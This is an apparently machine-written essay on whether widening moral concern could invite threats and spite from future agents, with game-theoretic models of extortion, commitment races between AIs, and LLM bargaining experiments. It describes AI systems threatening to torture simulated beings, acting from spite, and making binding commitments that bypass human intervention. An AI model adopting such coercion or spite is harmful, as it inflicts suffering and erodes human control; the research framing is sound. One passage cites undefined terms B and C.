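# Whether moral circle expansion could backfire by provoking threats and spite from future agents with different values

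## What moral circle expansion is, and the argument that it could increase deliberate harm

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account for their own sake. A farmer who treats a sick dog because it is in pain, but treats a sick cow only because a healthy cow sells for more, includes the dog in the circle but not the cow. Moral circle expansion is the widening of this set, or deliberate efforts to widen it, to include beings such as farmed animals, wild animals or digital minds that future technology might make capable of suffering.

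The usual case for expanding the moral circle is that people easily mistreat beings they think don't matter morally, so suffering should fall as more beings come to matter to them. Some researchers who work on preventing extreme future suffering suspect that expansion also has a drawback, because an agent who cares about more beings gives its enemies more ways to pressure and hurt it. If those enemies are powerful enough, they could deliberately harm the beings advocates meant to protect, when nobody would otherwise have had a reason to.

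### The circle and its growth

In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) credit the historian William Lecky with the first modern use of the image of a moral circle, in 1869. Lecky thought that moral standards differed greatly between periods but that the circle of "benevolent affections" had tended to include more individuals over time. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in 1981, arguing that human altruism began with helping family and that reasoning has since extended it to a much wider range of beings.

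Anthis and Paez describe moral concern as a gradient rather than a circle with a sharp boundary and the self at the centre. A being's place on the gradient depends on physical distance, social distance, similarity to oneself and other factors. At the top are beings whom a person cares about more than themselves, and at the bottom are beings whom they would prefer to see harmed. Psychologists measure this concern with a questionnaire called the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which roughly ranks family and friends first, followed by human out-groups, animals, plants and finally villains. Scores on the scale also predict how willing people are to sacrifice their own and their group's interests to help others, which is the sort of willingness that someone making threats would hope to exploit.

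Anthis and Paez distinguish the attitudinal moral circle, which people profess, from the behavioural moral circle, which their choices imply. The two can move in opposite directions. About 87 percent of adults in the United States believe that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet around 99 percent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. The attitudinal circle seems to be growing in some societies, but Anthis and Paez conclude that the behavioural circle has clearly narrowed, given the more than 100 billion animals on factory farms worldwide. The difference will matter for threats, because a person who only professes concern for hens will not give up much to spare them.

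Their definition of expansion is deliberately undemanding. A community's moral circle has expanded since some earlier time if, and only if, it now gives more moral consideration to some entities that it then gave less than full consideration. Those entities need not reach equal standing with anyone. The definition does not specify what qualifies a being for moral consideration, whether sentience (the capacity for good and bad experiences), rationality or simply being alive. Nor does it imply approval, so one can call a change an expansion and still think it a mistake. It also counts gains without subtracting losses, so a society that stopped caring about a group of a thousand and began caring about two hundred others would still have expanded its circle.

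The definition applies to one community at a time and doesn't require different communities' moral circles to expand together. Even within a single community, expansion is uneven. Many people in the West find eating dogs repellent, yet the welfare of fish gets hardly any discussion. The gaps between communities could be larger still. The worry about threats and spite presupposes that concern widens among some powerful agents but not among those who might oppose them ("uneven expansion" for short).

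### Risks of astronomical suffering

The researchers who raised the worry think mostly about s-risks, short for suffering risks. DiGiovanni's 2023 survey of the field, *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, uses an earlier definition by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who describe s-risks as risks of events that cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Significance is judged relative to all the future suffering that one should expect and over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) prefers a plainer wording from the s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann, which is severe suffering on a scale vastly beyond everything that has happened on Earth so far. A future with a great many happy lives can still qualify if the severe suffering is vast enough.

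Baumann also supplied the standard way of sorting these risks by their cause.

- An s-risk is **incidental** if the suffering is a side effect of something that somebody does for another purpose. A future civilisation might run simulations of evolution so detailed that the simulated animals can suffer, and leave the suffering in because removing it would cost effort or spoil the results.
- An s-risk is **agential** if an intelligent being causes the suffering on purpose. A dictator with advanced technology and a permanent hold on power might inflict enormous punishments on people who break the rules.
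- An s-risk is **natural** if the suffering happens without any agent's intervention. Animals on many other planets might be starving and falling ill, with nobody coming to help.

Wider moral concern could fairly directly reduce incidental and natural s-risks. A civilisation that cares about simulated animals will try to spare them, and one that cares about animals on distant planets might help them. Agential s-risks are different because the agent causing the suffering already pays attention to it. Since indifference isn't the cause, it is less obvious that more concern in the world would reduce these risks.

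DiGiovanni describes several ways deliberate harm on this scale could arise. Some people enjoy cruelty, and because sadism tends to occur together with manipulativeness and a lack of empathy, such people may be unusually good at getting power. Many more people feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require, and hostility towards an out-group can strengthen this feeling. AI systems could acquire a taste for harm if their training happened to reward it, or if they learned vengeful habits from human data. Training could also produce what DiGiovanni calls a near miss, in which a small error causes an AI that is supposed to reduce suffering to increase it instead. Harm could also result from conflict between AI systems. When two systems with different goals fail to reach a compromise, one may bring about things the other finds terrible purely as a tactic,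 even though neither wants them for their own sake and both would have been better off with a deal.

### Where the worry comes from

Little has been written about the worry that moral circle expansion could backfire. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Tobias Baumann asked whether people who want less future suffering should put their effort into spreading values. Baumann used "moral advocacy" to mean activity that influences what people value, including argument, campaigning, and good practical work that shows what the values amount to. Baumann also listed values that might be worth spreading, starting with a wider moral circle.

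Baumann saw robustness as one of the attractions of moral advocacy. Plans that depend on a particular technology can fail because the forecast behind them was wrong, whereas people who share one's values will look for ways to act on those values even in circumstances that no one foresaw. But Baumann added in brackets that, on some considerations, moral advocacy "may be less robust than it seems", mentioned some unpolished material on the subject, and invited interested readers to get in touch. Baumann did not say in the essay what the considerations were, and the link between this remark and threats or spite is an inference from what Baumann wrote two years later.

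The essay's own assumptions leave room for such a problem. Baumann explicitly assumed that advocating a set of values increases the number of people who hold them, that better values lead to better actions, and that human values have a non-negligible influence on the future. All of these could be true and the plan could still backfire, because they don't cover how agents who were never persuaded will treat those who were. Baumann did consider opponents, but only as rival campaigners who might win people over to the opposite value. An opponent could also exploit a convert's compassion without persuading anyone.

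Baumann made the argument explicit in *Risk factors for s-risks*, published in February 2019, which lists conditions that make s-risks more likely or more severe (Baumann, 2019). One is a lack of effort to prevent s-risks. A possible reason for that lack is indifference, because powerful actors with a narrow moral circle may disregard what happens to animals or artificial minds. In a footnote to that sentence, Baumann limits the point to incidental and natural s-risks. The effect on agential s-risks is unclear, because "more compassion may also lead to an increase in agential s-risks". The footnote also appears in the version on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks.

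The footnote gives no mechanism, example or estimate of the effect's size. Baumann called the effect on agential s-risks unclear, which leaves open the possibility that compassion reduces them on balance. In the main text, Baumann still treats a narrow moral circle as a danger.

A reader could construct a mechanism from other passages in the same essay, though none of them refers back to compassion as a possible cause. Baumann expected strongly diverging values to make conflicts more likely to escalate, and to make it more likely that some actors will want to hurt others out of hatred, sadism or vengeance. Baumann also considered a future in which defence is much easier than attack, for instance because of the distances between galaxies. Each power would then be safe from invasion, but nobody could stop it from creating suffering inside its own territory. Baumann thought that rules against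 deliberate harm, and against threatening it, would help prevent the worst outcomes even in a polarised world.

DiGiovanni's guide, which came out four years later, discusses how moral circle expansion might backfire. It credits expansion with reducing incidental s-risks, natural s-risks and "some forms of" agential ones, without specifying which forms. It then describes two ways expansion could do harm. First, future civilisations that see more kinds of life as valuable might create more of them, and some of those lives could be miserable. Second, a near miss would be far worse in an AI trained to attend to a wider range of beings, because the AI would make all of those beings suffer.

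The near miss connects wider concern to deliberate harm through an accident in the caring system's training. Threats and spite instead involve a second agent that understands well what the first agent cares about and acts on that knowledge. DiGiovanni describes this kind of conflict in the section on the causes of agential s-risks, which does not discuss moral circles. The guide also gives a broader caution that applies here, that interventions that influence many features of the future at once, as value change does, can go wrong in more ways than narrowly targeted ones.

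Other writers have come close to this argument. Anthis and Paez, who want expansion to be a priority, name revenge, threats, sadism and blackmail as motives for building computer hardware designed to produce as much suffering as possible, and think this may be the most hazardous s-risk scenario. But they do not ask whether a larger circle would strengthen the motives for blackmail. The danger of expansion they discuss is that a society might include beings who do not merit it and spread limited resources too thinly. Knutsson's survey of the field suggests that ideas favourable to revenge and to carrying out threats are plausible risk factors, and reports concern for all sentient beings as a proposed remedy, but does not discuss how the two might interact. Vinding, in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, discusses a related remark by the essayist Brian Tomasik that more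 compassion by itself could increase suffering. The mechanism there is different, because people who care about wild animals in a general way tend to want more habitat preserved, which would mean more animals living hard lives. There is also separate work on spite in AI systems, such as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, which is about how training might produce it.

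No published paper seems to be devoted to the argument itself, so it has received very little criticism or defence. Anyone who wants to assess it has to piece it together first.

### The argument in six premises

Assembled from these pieces, it runs as follows.

1. Advocacy today makes some powerful future agents care about more beings than they otherwise would.
2. Other powerful agents will exist alongside them and will have different values.
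3. These other agents will be able to harm the beings in question at low cost to themselves.
4. The concern itself gives them a reason to do so, either because the harm is useful as leverage over those who care or because they want to hurt those who care.
5. They inflict some of this harm, and it comes on top of the harm that would have happened anyway.
6. The suffering that this adds exceeds the suffering that wider concern prevents.

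The first premise depends on who holds power as well as on what people value. Changing the values of people with no influence on the far future gives a future threatener no leverage. But advocacy could matter a great deal if it reached the people whose values steer a civilisation at the moment of value lock-in, after which those values can no longer change. Anthis and Paez mention one way lock-in might happen, which is an AI system taking over as the main decision-maker in society.

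Premise 2 is that power will be divided among agents with different values. If a single agent with a wide moral circle controlled everything, nobody would be left to threaten it. Baumann thought it "not-too-unlikely" that many actors with different goals will persist for a very long time, and pointed out that even an eventual single ruler would emerge from a world with several powers. The agents' values must differ but need not be opposed, so an agent that wants more territory and has no view about animals satisfies the premise.

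Whether premise 3 holds depends on technology. The harm is easiest to inflict if the victims can be digital, because an agent with enough computing power would not have to capture anyone. It could create the victims in its own territory, out of reach of the agents who care about them.

Premise 4 is the most distinctive part of the argument, and it combines two different motives. A threatener says it will cause harm unless its target gives way. It may have no interest in suffering itself, and would threaten a cathedral instead if the target cared more about cathedrals. A spiteful agent wants the other side to lose as an end in itself, and will accept some loss to bring that about. Unlike hatred of the victims, both motives depend on somebody caring about them. A person who hates pigs has a reason to hurt pigs whether or not anyone objects, so wider concern for pigs did not create that reason.

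Premise 5 is needed separately because a motive to threaten doesn't always lead to suffering. If the target gives in, the threatener has no need to carry out the threat, so the target loses something but the animals or digital minds are unharmed. Spite leads to harm more directly, because harm is the agent's goal. In both cases, the harm must be additional to what would have happened anyway. If a threatener would have threatened a rival's own citizens, but instead threatens simulated animals because the rival has come to care about them too, the victims change and total suffering may or may not rise.

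If the first five premises are true, wider concern adds some expected suffering through threats and spite. Expansion increases suffering overall only if it adds more expected suffering than it prevents, which is premise 6. To use invented numbers, if advocacy would prevent 100 units of expected suffering and add 5, somebody who wants less suffering should support it, but if it would prevent 100 and add 300, they should oppose it, even though the first five premises are true in both cases.

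B also includes some deliberate harm. An agent with a wide moral circle will not torture the beings inside it for its own ends and may stop others from doing so. DiGiovanni may have had this partly in mind when crediting expansion with reducing some agential s-risks. The comparison is therefore not simply between less incidental suffering and more deliberate suffering.

The number of steps in the argument does not settle premise 6 either. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of the first five premises has a one-in-two chance of being true given the ones before it. The probability that all five hold is then about 3 percent. But C depends on both that probability and how much suffering would follow if they all hold, and an agent that sets out to cause suffering can probably cause more of it, and worse, than one that causes it by accident. The other five premises could also be true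 even if premise 6 is false, so an advocate who thinks B is far larger than C still has a reason to ask whether the same B is available with a smaller C.

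## How concern for others can be used as leverage, and when threats are carried out

A threat need not hurt anyone, even when the person making it is serious. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob leaves, Alice doesn't run the advertisements and keeps her $100. If he stays and she carries out the threat, she is $100 poorer, his business is worse off, and nobody has gained anything.

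Alice's threat works because Bob cares about his business. If he cared enough about hens, she could get the same result by threatening to mistreat a thousand of them. His concern would then give her a new reason to hurt hens. How often she would actually harm them depends on how much Bob cares, what Alice believes about him, and what she would lose by carrying out the threat.

### When a threat is worth making

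Let H be the suffering that the threatener says it will cause, and x the concession it demands. The target's concern for the victims, c, is the amount the target would give up to prevent one unit of that suffering. The target also has to estimate the chance, p, that refusing will really lead to the harm. A target that simply weighs its costs gives in if

p·c·H > x.

Suppose the threatened harm, H, is 100 units, the amount the target would give up to prevent each unit, c, is 0.2, and the target thinks the threatener is 80 percent likely to carry out the threat. The target would then concede up to 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16, so it would concede 10 but not 20. If c is zero, the target concedes nothing, however large H is.

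The threatener has its own sum to do. Assume it can commit itself, so that refusal always leads to the harm, and that inflicting the harm costs it k. If it expects the target to refuse with probability q, it gains x with probability 1−q and loses k with probability q. Making the threat pays if

(1−q)x > qk.

If a threatener demands 10 and would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, it expects to benefit from threatening only when q, the probability that the target refuses, is below two thirds. At q = 0.6, it expects to gain 4 and lose 3, so it makes the threat. At q = 0.7, it expects to gain 3 and lose 3.5, so it doesn't.

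The victims' expected suffering is q times H if the threatener makes the threat, and zero if it doesn't. When refusal is nearly certain, they are safe because nobody threatens them. They are in most danger when q is just below the threshold, where the threat is still worth making but the target usually refuses. Their expected suffering is 0.6H at q = 0.6, but only 0.1H at q = 0.1, when the target nearly always gives in.

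For moral circle expansion, this implies that moderate concern for hens could be worse for them than either indifference or deep concern. Suppose H and x stay fixed while a society's concern for hens grows from nothing. At first, threats against hens would fail too often to be worth making. Once concern is strong enough to bring the chance of refusal below two thirds, expected harm jumps from zero to almost two thirds of H, then declines as concern deepens further.

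Devotion also has a drawback, because the devoted society hands over 10 almost every time. If it would have spent those resources on preventing suffering elsewhere, successful threats also hurt those it would have helped, even though the threatener never harms them directly.

The threshold depends heavily on k. If k, the threatener's loss from carrying out the harm, is only 1, a demand of 10 is worth making whenever the chance of refusal is below about 91 percent, and expected harm can reach 0.9H. If the threatener gains from the cruelty, through publicity, a fearsome reputation or enjoyment, k is negative and the threat is worth making even if refusal is certain.

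### Bigger demands, bigger harms and repeated threats

The hump-shaped relationship between concern and harm depends on the demand being fixed, but a competent threatener would demand more from a target that cares more. Suppose instead that the threatener picks the demand with the highest expected gain for itself. It doesn't know how much the target cares, and considers every level of concern from zero to some maximum equally likely. The threatened harm is 20 units, inflicting it would reduce the threatener's own payoff by 5, and the target believes the threat.

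| Highest concern the target might have | Most profitable demand | Chance of refusal | Expected harm (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | no threat | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | about 44% | 8.75 |

Now extra concern never makes the victims safer. The threatener responds by demanding more, the less concerned targets refuse, and expected harm rises towards half of H. A different guess about the target would give different figures, so the table is not a forecast. But it does cast doubt on the idea that a society could protect the victims simply by caring so much that it always gives in.

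The threatener can also choose the size of the harm. To extract a concession worth 10 from a target whose concern is 0.1, it must threaten more than 100 units of suffering. If concern is 0.001, it must threaten more than 10,000. Weak concern for very large numbers of beings could therefore invite enormous threats if the threatener can inflict enormous harms using few resources, which might be possible if the victims are simulated and it has computing power to spare. For a given demand, stronger concern helps because a smaller threatened harm is enough to move the target.

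A calculating target refuses less often as the threatened harm grows, which partly offsets the increase in harm. Targets who refuse on principle do so however large the threat is. Suppose that 5 percent of targets never give in and that the threatener can't tell which ones they are. Threatening 100 units of suffering then causes 5 units on average, and threatening 10,000 causes 500. The threatener loses little from these refusals, because the other 95 percent of targets give in.

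Repeated threats make things worse for a target that usually gives in. If each demand has a 10 percent chance of refusal and the threatener comes back up to ten times, stopping only when refused, the chance that it eventually inflicts the harm is about 65 percent. A target that expects repeated demands will compare the harm with the total cost of giving in each time, and may refuse the first demand. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives the example of a bully demanding lunch money. Even an agent that looks only at consequences won't hand it over if doing so invites much more bullying later. Kokotajlo adds that such an agent may still give in when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little.

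A caring target might instead adopt a firm policy of never giving in to threats. If the threatener knows about the policy and believes the target will follow it, q is 1 and there is no point in threatening, however much the target cares. Concern creates leverage only when the target is also willing to give in. But the policy protects nobody if the threatener hasn't heard of it, or suspects that the target will abandon it when real victims are at risk. A target that could prevent a loss of 1,000 by giving up 10 has a very strong reason to make an exception. The more the target cares, the stronger that reason is, and the more reasonable it is for a threatener to make the threat in the hope of an exception.

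### Why rational agents might fail to reach a deal

Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than they needed to be. Suppose the harm would lose the target 6 and inflicting it would lose the threatener 5. If the threatener demands 10, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, they lose 11 between them. Both would have preferred a transfer of 3 from the target to the threatener. Two intelligent agents should be able to see this, so it is not obvious why they would ever reach the worse outcome.

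In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon raised the same puzzle about war. He pointed out that both sides would have done better to agree on the final settlement without fighting, so an explanation of war has to show what stopped them from finding a bargain beforehand, not just that each expected to gain more than it would lose. Fearon thought only two explanations were convincing if the states are rational.

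The first is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, war seems worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, war seems worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon noted that sharing what they know would in principle bring their estimates together. They don't share it because each gets better terms by looking stronger or more determined than it is.

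Fearon also showed that war can happen even when the two sides agree about their relative strength. In the model, one state seizes some territory and the other either accepts the loss or fights. If the first state knew exactly how much the second would lose by fighting, it would take as much as it could without starting a war. Since it doesn't know, taking more also means risking more, and under very broad conditions its best choice carries some chance of war. The threatener in the table above is in a similar position, because it doesn't know how much the target cares.

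A threatener could ask its target whether it cares about simulated animals, but it couldn't rely on the answer, because a target that expects extortion has reason to say no whether or not that is true. Fearon proved a version of this for states, in which one state decides how much to seize from another. If the second state can announce anything without penalty, it will say whatever leads to the smallest seizure, so the first learns nothing from what it says. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice because they expected Russia to bluff, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

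Costly actions are more believable than words because a less determined state would be reluctant to take them. Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilising troops. A society that spends heavily on sparing animals gives similar evidence of its concern, which it can't easily undo by claiming indifference. If a society talks warmly about hens but eats them from factory farms, threateners have to guess how much it cares, and some will guess wrong.

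Fearon's second explanation is that at least one side can't be trusted to keep to the bargain. A threatener has to convince the target both that it will inflict the harm if the target refuses and that it will leave the victims alone if the target gives in. The second promise is hard to make believable when the threatener keeps the means to repeat the threat. A target that expects another demand next year may see little point in giving in this year, even if one final concession would have suited both sides.

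The first promise is difficult for a different reason. Once the target has refused, the threatener loses k by inflicting the harm and can no longer win the concession. A threatener that cares only about future consequences and has no reputation to protect would back down. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed how a party can escape this problem by binding itself in advance so that it cannot back down. But the target must notice this commitment and believe it. In the first worked example, a target that puts the chance of harm at 20 percent instead of 80 values the danger at only 4 and refuses a demand of 10. If the threatener really has bound itself, the victims suffer because the target doubted the threat.

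These failures could persist among machines. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's kind of analysis to artificial general intelligence, argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AIs and humans, because AIs are hard to interpret, their capabilities are hard to measure, and humans and AIs might draw different conclusions from the same information. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers advanced AIs more generally and separates two possibilities. Such AIs might fail to avoid conflict that is harmful by their own standards, because capability alone doesn't solve the bargaining problem. Or they might lose very little from a conflict that humans would find terrible. The second possibility corresponds to a small k in the model, and better bargaining skills would not remove the temptation to gamble.

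Real agents may not weigh costs this way. In preliminary experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some language models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the user suspended a campaign. Even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to ordinary threats. The researchers had to add instructions to get more varied and discriminating behaviour. They ran their fine-tuning in April 2024, on models that are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But they do show that an agent can be easy to coerce for reasons unrelated to what it cares about.

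### Commitments made too early

If committing first gives an advantage, each side will want to commit before the other. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

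Kokotajlo argues that agents are both "bullies" and "cowards" if they choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to whatever commitments others have already made, even malicious ones. Each agent does better by committing before it learns what the others have done, although they would all benefit from learning more first.

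In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they are locked into war, although neither set out to exploit anyone. Firmly refusing to give in to extortion can therefore lead to conflict, because the policy needs a definition of a threat, and the other side may not share it.

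The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler case in its research agenda of April 2026. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource, but neither can verify what the other has done until after a delay. Both might therefore lock in the demand before discovering that the two demands are incompatible. They could avoid this if each demanded 60 percent unless it found that the other had made a conflicting commitment. But each might prefer the unconditional demand, reasoning that a rival who knows it will back down can ask for more.

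The worst case for moral circle expansion would be one in which a compassionate agent binds itself to refuse all extortion and a rival binds itself to torture simulated beings if refused, each before learning of the other's commitment. The rival would then be certain to carry out its threat. If either agent had known of the other's commitment first, it would probably have chosen differently.

In response to the objection that threats and costly fights are rather rare among humans today, Kokotajlo argues that humans can hardly ever bind themselves completely, whereas an AI might do so by altering its code. Some AIs might also be harder to retaliate against or care less about their reputation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that letting AI agents make binding commitments is a natural way to help them trust each other, but the same ability could make threats credible and extortion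 easier. Those commitments may be believable only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives people a reason to hand more control to the AIs.

These arguments do not establish that commitment races will happen. Kokotajlo describes the claims as weakly held, denies that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and is not certain that the problem is big. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects binding commitments to allow new forms of cooperation, since an AI could promise to cooperate with anyone who has made the same promise. The arguments do show that greater intelligence would not automatically keep q at zero or one, where threats do no harm to their victims.

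### Kidnapping and human shields

Kidnapping for ransom is a familiar human example of this kind of threat. Kidnappers hold someone a family or government cares about, and usually have no quarrel with the victim. Some governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have policies against paying terrorists, to convince kidnappers that they have nothing to gain.

In the model's terms, such a policy is meant to push q above the threshold. It could still fail to protect a country's own citizens if kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can reach. Kidnappers would then decide based on how often foreigners' governments pay on average, and would learn only afterwards whether a particular hostage's government will. A country that refused would help to lower the average profit from kidnapping, but its own citizens would suffer for the refusal. Some kidnappers also have a negative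 k. In 2014 Islamic State filmed the killing of American and British hostages and used the films as propaganda, so it benefited even when a ransom was refused. Future agents that refuse extortion could face the same problems if threateners can't tell them apart from agents that give in, or if threateners have their own reasons for wanting the harm.

Human shields show the role of concern even more directly, because placing captives beside a target deters only an enemy who cares whether they live. In May 1995, after NATO aircraft bombed ammunition depots near Pale in Bosnia, Bosnian Serb forces seized several hundred United Nations peacekeepers and chained some of them to possible targets. The air strikes stopped, and the Serbs released the captives over the following weeks. NATO began a much larger bombing campaign at the end of August, by which time the United Nations had moved exposed troops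 out of reach. NATO governments still cared about the peacekeepers, but their opponents could no longer seize them as easily.

This tactic can work even on an attacker who is personally indifferent to the deaths, if its allies or voters would be outraged. Similarly, a ruler who cares nothing for digital minds might give way to protect them if the public's moral circle had expanded to include them. Bosnia illustrates the mechanism, but people remember dramatic cases, and we can't tell from one success how often shields work or estimate q.

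### What wider concern adds to leverage that already exists

Future agents who make threats might prefer victims much weaker than peacekeepers. Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, lists several ways powerful beings might use less powerful ones, including "threatening to create and torture beings that a rival cares about". Anthis suspects that creating intense suffering might be a more useful tool than creating intense happiness. One can promise a rival happiness in return for a concession, but threats tend to motivate more strongly, and destroying is easier than creating.

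Anthis thought threats against powerful beings, such as citizens of one's own country, achieve less than threats against weaker or more distant beings, and that distant victims might become more common in future. The same footnote also gives two reasons to worry less about threats. Some social norms favour promises over threats because promises are better for society as a whole, and threats often go unfulfilled because the other party avoids the action that would have triggered them, which is the low-q case in the model. Anthis favoured expanding the moral circle but did not discuss whether doing so would give threateners more leverage.

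The literature on s-risks includes a scenario in which rivals use an AI's concern for others as leverage. Developers succeed in giving an AI humane values, but it has to compete for control of the future with other AIs that lack them. The rivals threaten to do things that are terrible by human standards, hoping that the humane AI will surrender its resources and drop out. The humane AI would never inflict such harm itself, but the rivals would have no reason to make the threat if no agent had humane values. The same could happen much later, if a compassionate civilisation expanding into space met an alien one. If the humane AI gave in, nobody would carry out the threat, but an agent indifferent to suffering would control more of the future.

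One could object that agents with narrow concerns can be extorted too. A selfish dictator wants to stay alive, and most people will give up a great deal to protect their children. If a threatener can already get everything it wants by threatening the dictator's life, it gains nothing more when the dictator starts to care about hens. On this view, only the additional leverage counts against moral circle expansion, and that may be small.

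The objection is right that moral circle expansion is not responsible for every threat a compassionate agent might face. How much new leverage it creates depends on whom threateners can harm. Powerful agents guard themselves and their families well, and might be almost untouchable in a future where defence is much easier than attack. But nobody can guard all possible victims if a rival can create new ones on its own computers. Threatening to harm those victims gives the rival leverage over an agent that cares about suffering wherever it occurs, but not over one that cares only about its own territory. Wider concern could therefore add the most leverage over the agents who are otherwise hardest to threaten.

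Concern for others can change who gets hurt by threats, even when it adds no leverage. Suppose a ruler would give up 10 units of resources to save their own life and also 10 to spare a million simulated animals. A threatener can extract the same amount with either threat, so the ruler's compassion has added no leverage. But if the ruler refuses and the threat is carried out, the first threat kills one person and the second makes a million animals suffer. A threat that only replaces an older one can therefore add a great deal of suffering if it has more victims.

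## Where spite comes from and how wider concern gives it more to attack

A spiteful agent wants its rival to lose, and if the rival cares about hens, hurting hens is one way to bring that about. Because the agent isn't asking for anything, neither giving in nor a firm policy of refusing would protect the victims.

### Telling spite apart from other motives

Spite is a desire for another agent's loss as an end in itself, strong enough that the spiteful agent will sacrifice something to cause it. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) uses much the same definition and treats spite as altruism with the sign reversed. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines spite more broadly, to include any agent's intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. That includes vengefulness, which is better treated separately because it requires a grievance.

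Suppose an agent, S, runs a simulation in which animals suffer, and a rival, A, wants the suffering to end. An observer could learn a lot about S's motive from what would make S stop, but could not identify it from the suffering alone.

| Motive | What S wants | What would make S stop |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A concession | A gives S what it demanded |
| Retribution | A to suffer for a wrong | S learns that A did nothing wrong |
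| Sadism | The animals' suffering | S learns that the animals feel nothing |
| Envy | Not to be worse off than A | S overtakes A by other means |
| Indifference | Something else, such as data | S finds an equally cheap method without suffering |
| Spite | A's loss | A stops caring about the animals |

If A stopped caring about the animals, a threatener would stop targeting them, and so would an agent using them to take revenge on A, but a sadist would continue.

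Motives are hard to separate in practice. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* contrasts two experiments in which animals could cut off a partner's food. Chimpanzees were most likely to do so after a theft, which looks like punishment. When the partner had more food, capuchin monkeys were equally likely to cut it off no matter how the partner had got it. The paper treats the capuchins as spiteful, but by the test in the table they might have been envious.

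### Why concern gives a spiteful agent something to attack

Suppose S values its own payoff minus s times A's well-being. A's well-being is its own payoff plus c times the welfare of the beings in its moral circle. As in the model of threats, c is A's concern per unit of suffering, H is the suffering inflicted, and k is what inflicting it costs. Harming the beings lowers A's well-being by c·H, so S gains s·c·H and goes ahead if

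s·c·H > k.

With s = 0.1, c = 0.5, H = 100 and k = 2, S gains 5 and loses 2 by inflicting the harm, so it does. If A didn't care about the beings, c would be zero, and S would gain nothing and refrain. S's gain exceeds its loss only when c is above 0.2. Deeper concern never makes the victims safer here, whereas a threatener with a fixed demand usually gets what it wants from a target who cares deeply about the victims, and so doesn't harm them.

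The amount of suffering S can cause per unit of resources matters as much as how spiteful S is. If one unit of resources produces h units of suffering, S gains by spending it on harm when s·c·h is greater than 1. With c at 0.5 and h at 4, s would have to be above 0.5, which means S would give up 50 cents to make A lose a dollar. If cheap computing raised h to 1,000, any s above 0.002 would be enough. An agent whose desire for harm fades as it causes more would stop sooner than this formula implies, but even very mild spite could be dangerous if producing suffering took few enough resources.

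S's own concern for the victims can offset its spite, even if that concern is much weaker than A's. If S would give up 0.05 to prevent a unit of suffering, it loses 5 from the harm in the example, which cancels its whole gain even if inflicting the harm uses none of S's resources. In general, S has nothing to gain from hurting the beings if it cares about them at least s times as much as A does. With s at 0.1, a tenth of A's concern is enough. Spite of this kind therefore depends on moral concern expanding unevenly, and the milder the spite, the more uneven the expansion has to be.

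Some spiteful agents may want A to feel bad, not just to have its wishes frustrated. They would gain nothing by harming simulated animals in secret or in a galaxy that A can't observe, but they would have a reason to publicise the harm. S may also have better ways to hurt A. If S could spend 2 on destroying property that A values at 80, it would gain 8 instead of the 5 it would gain by harming the animals, so with only 2 to spend it would leave the animals alone. As with threats, wider concern matters most when A itself is hard to reach.

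### How natural selection can favour spite

Spite is hard to explain by natural selection, because an animal that pays to hurt others should leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't. Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it reduces the lifetime reproduction of both the actor and the victim, whatever either of them feels. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had a general rule for when social behaviour spreads:

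−C + R·B > 0,

where C is the cost to the actor, B is the effect on the recipient and R is how closely the two are related. Since B is negative for a victim, spite can spread only if R is negative too. In 1970 Hamilton proposed that it could be, if one measures relatedness against the rest of the population.

*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) measures an attacker's relatedness to its victims, R, by comparing them with those who benefit from their removal. Suppose an insect larva has a 10 percent chance of sharing a given gene with the larvae it attacks, and a 40 percent chance of sharing it with those that then get the food. R is then (0.1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or −0.5. If an attack leaves the victims with 4 fewer surviving offspring, natural selection favours it as long as the attacker loses fewer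 than 2.

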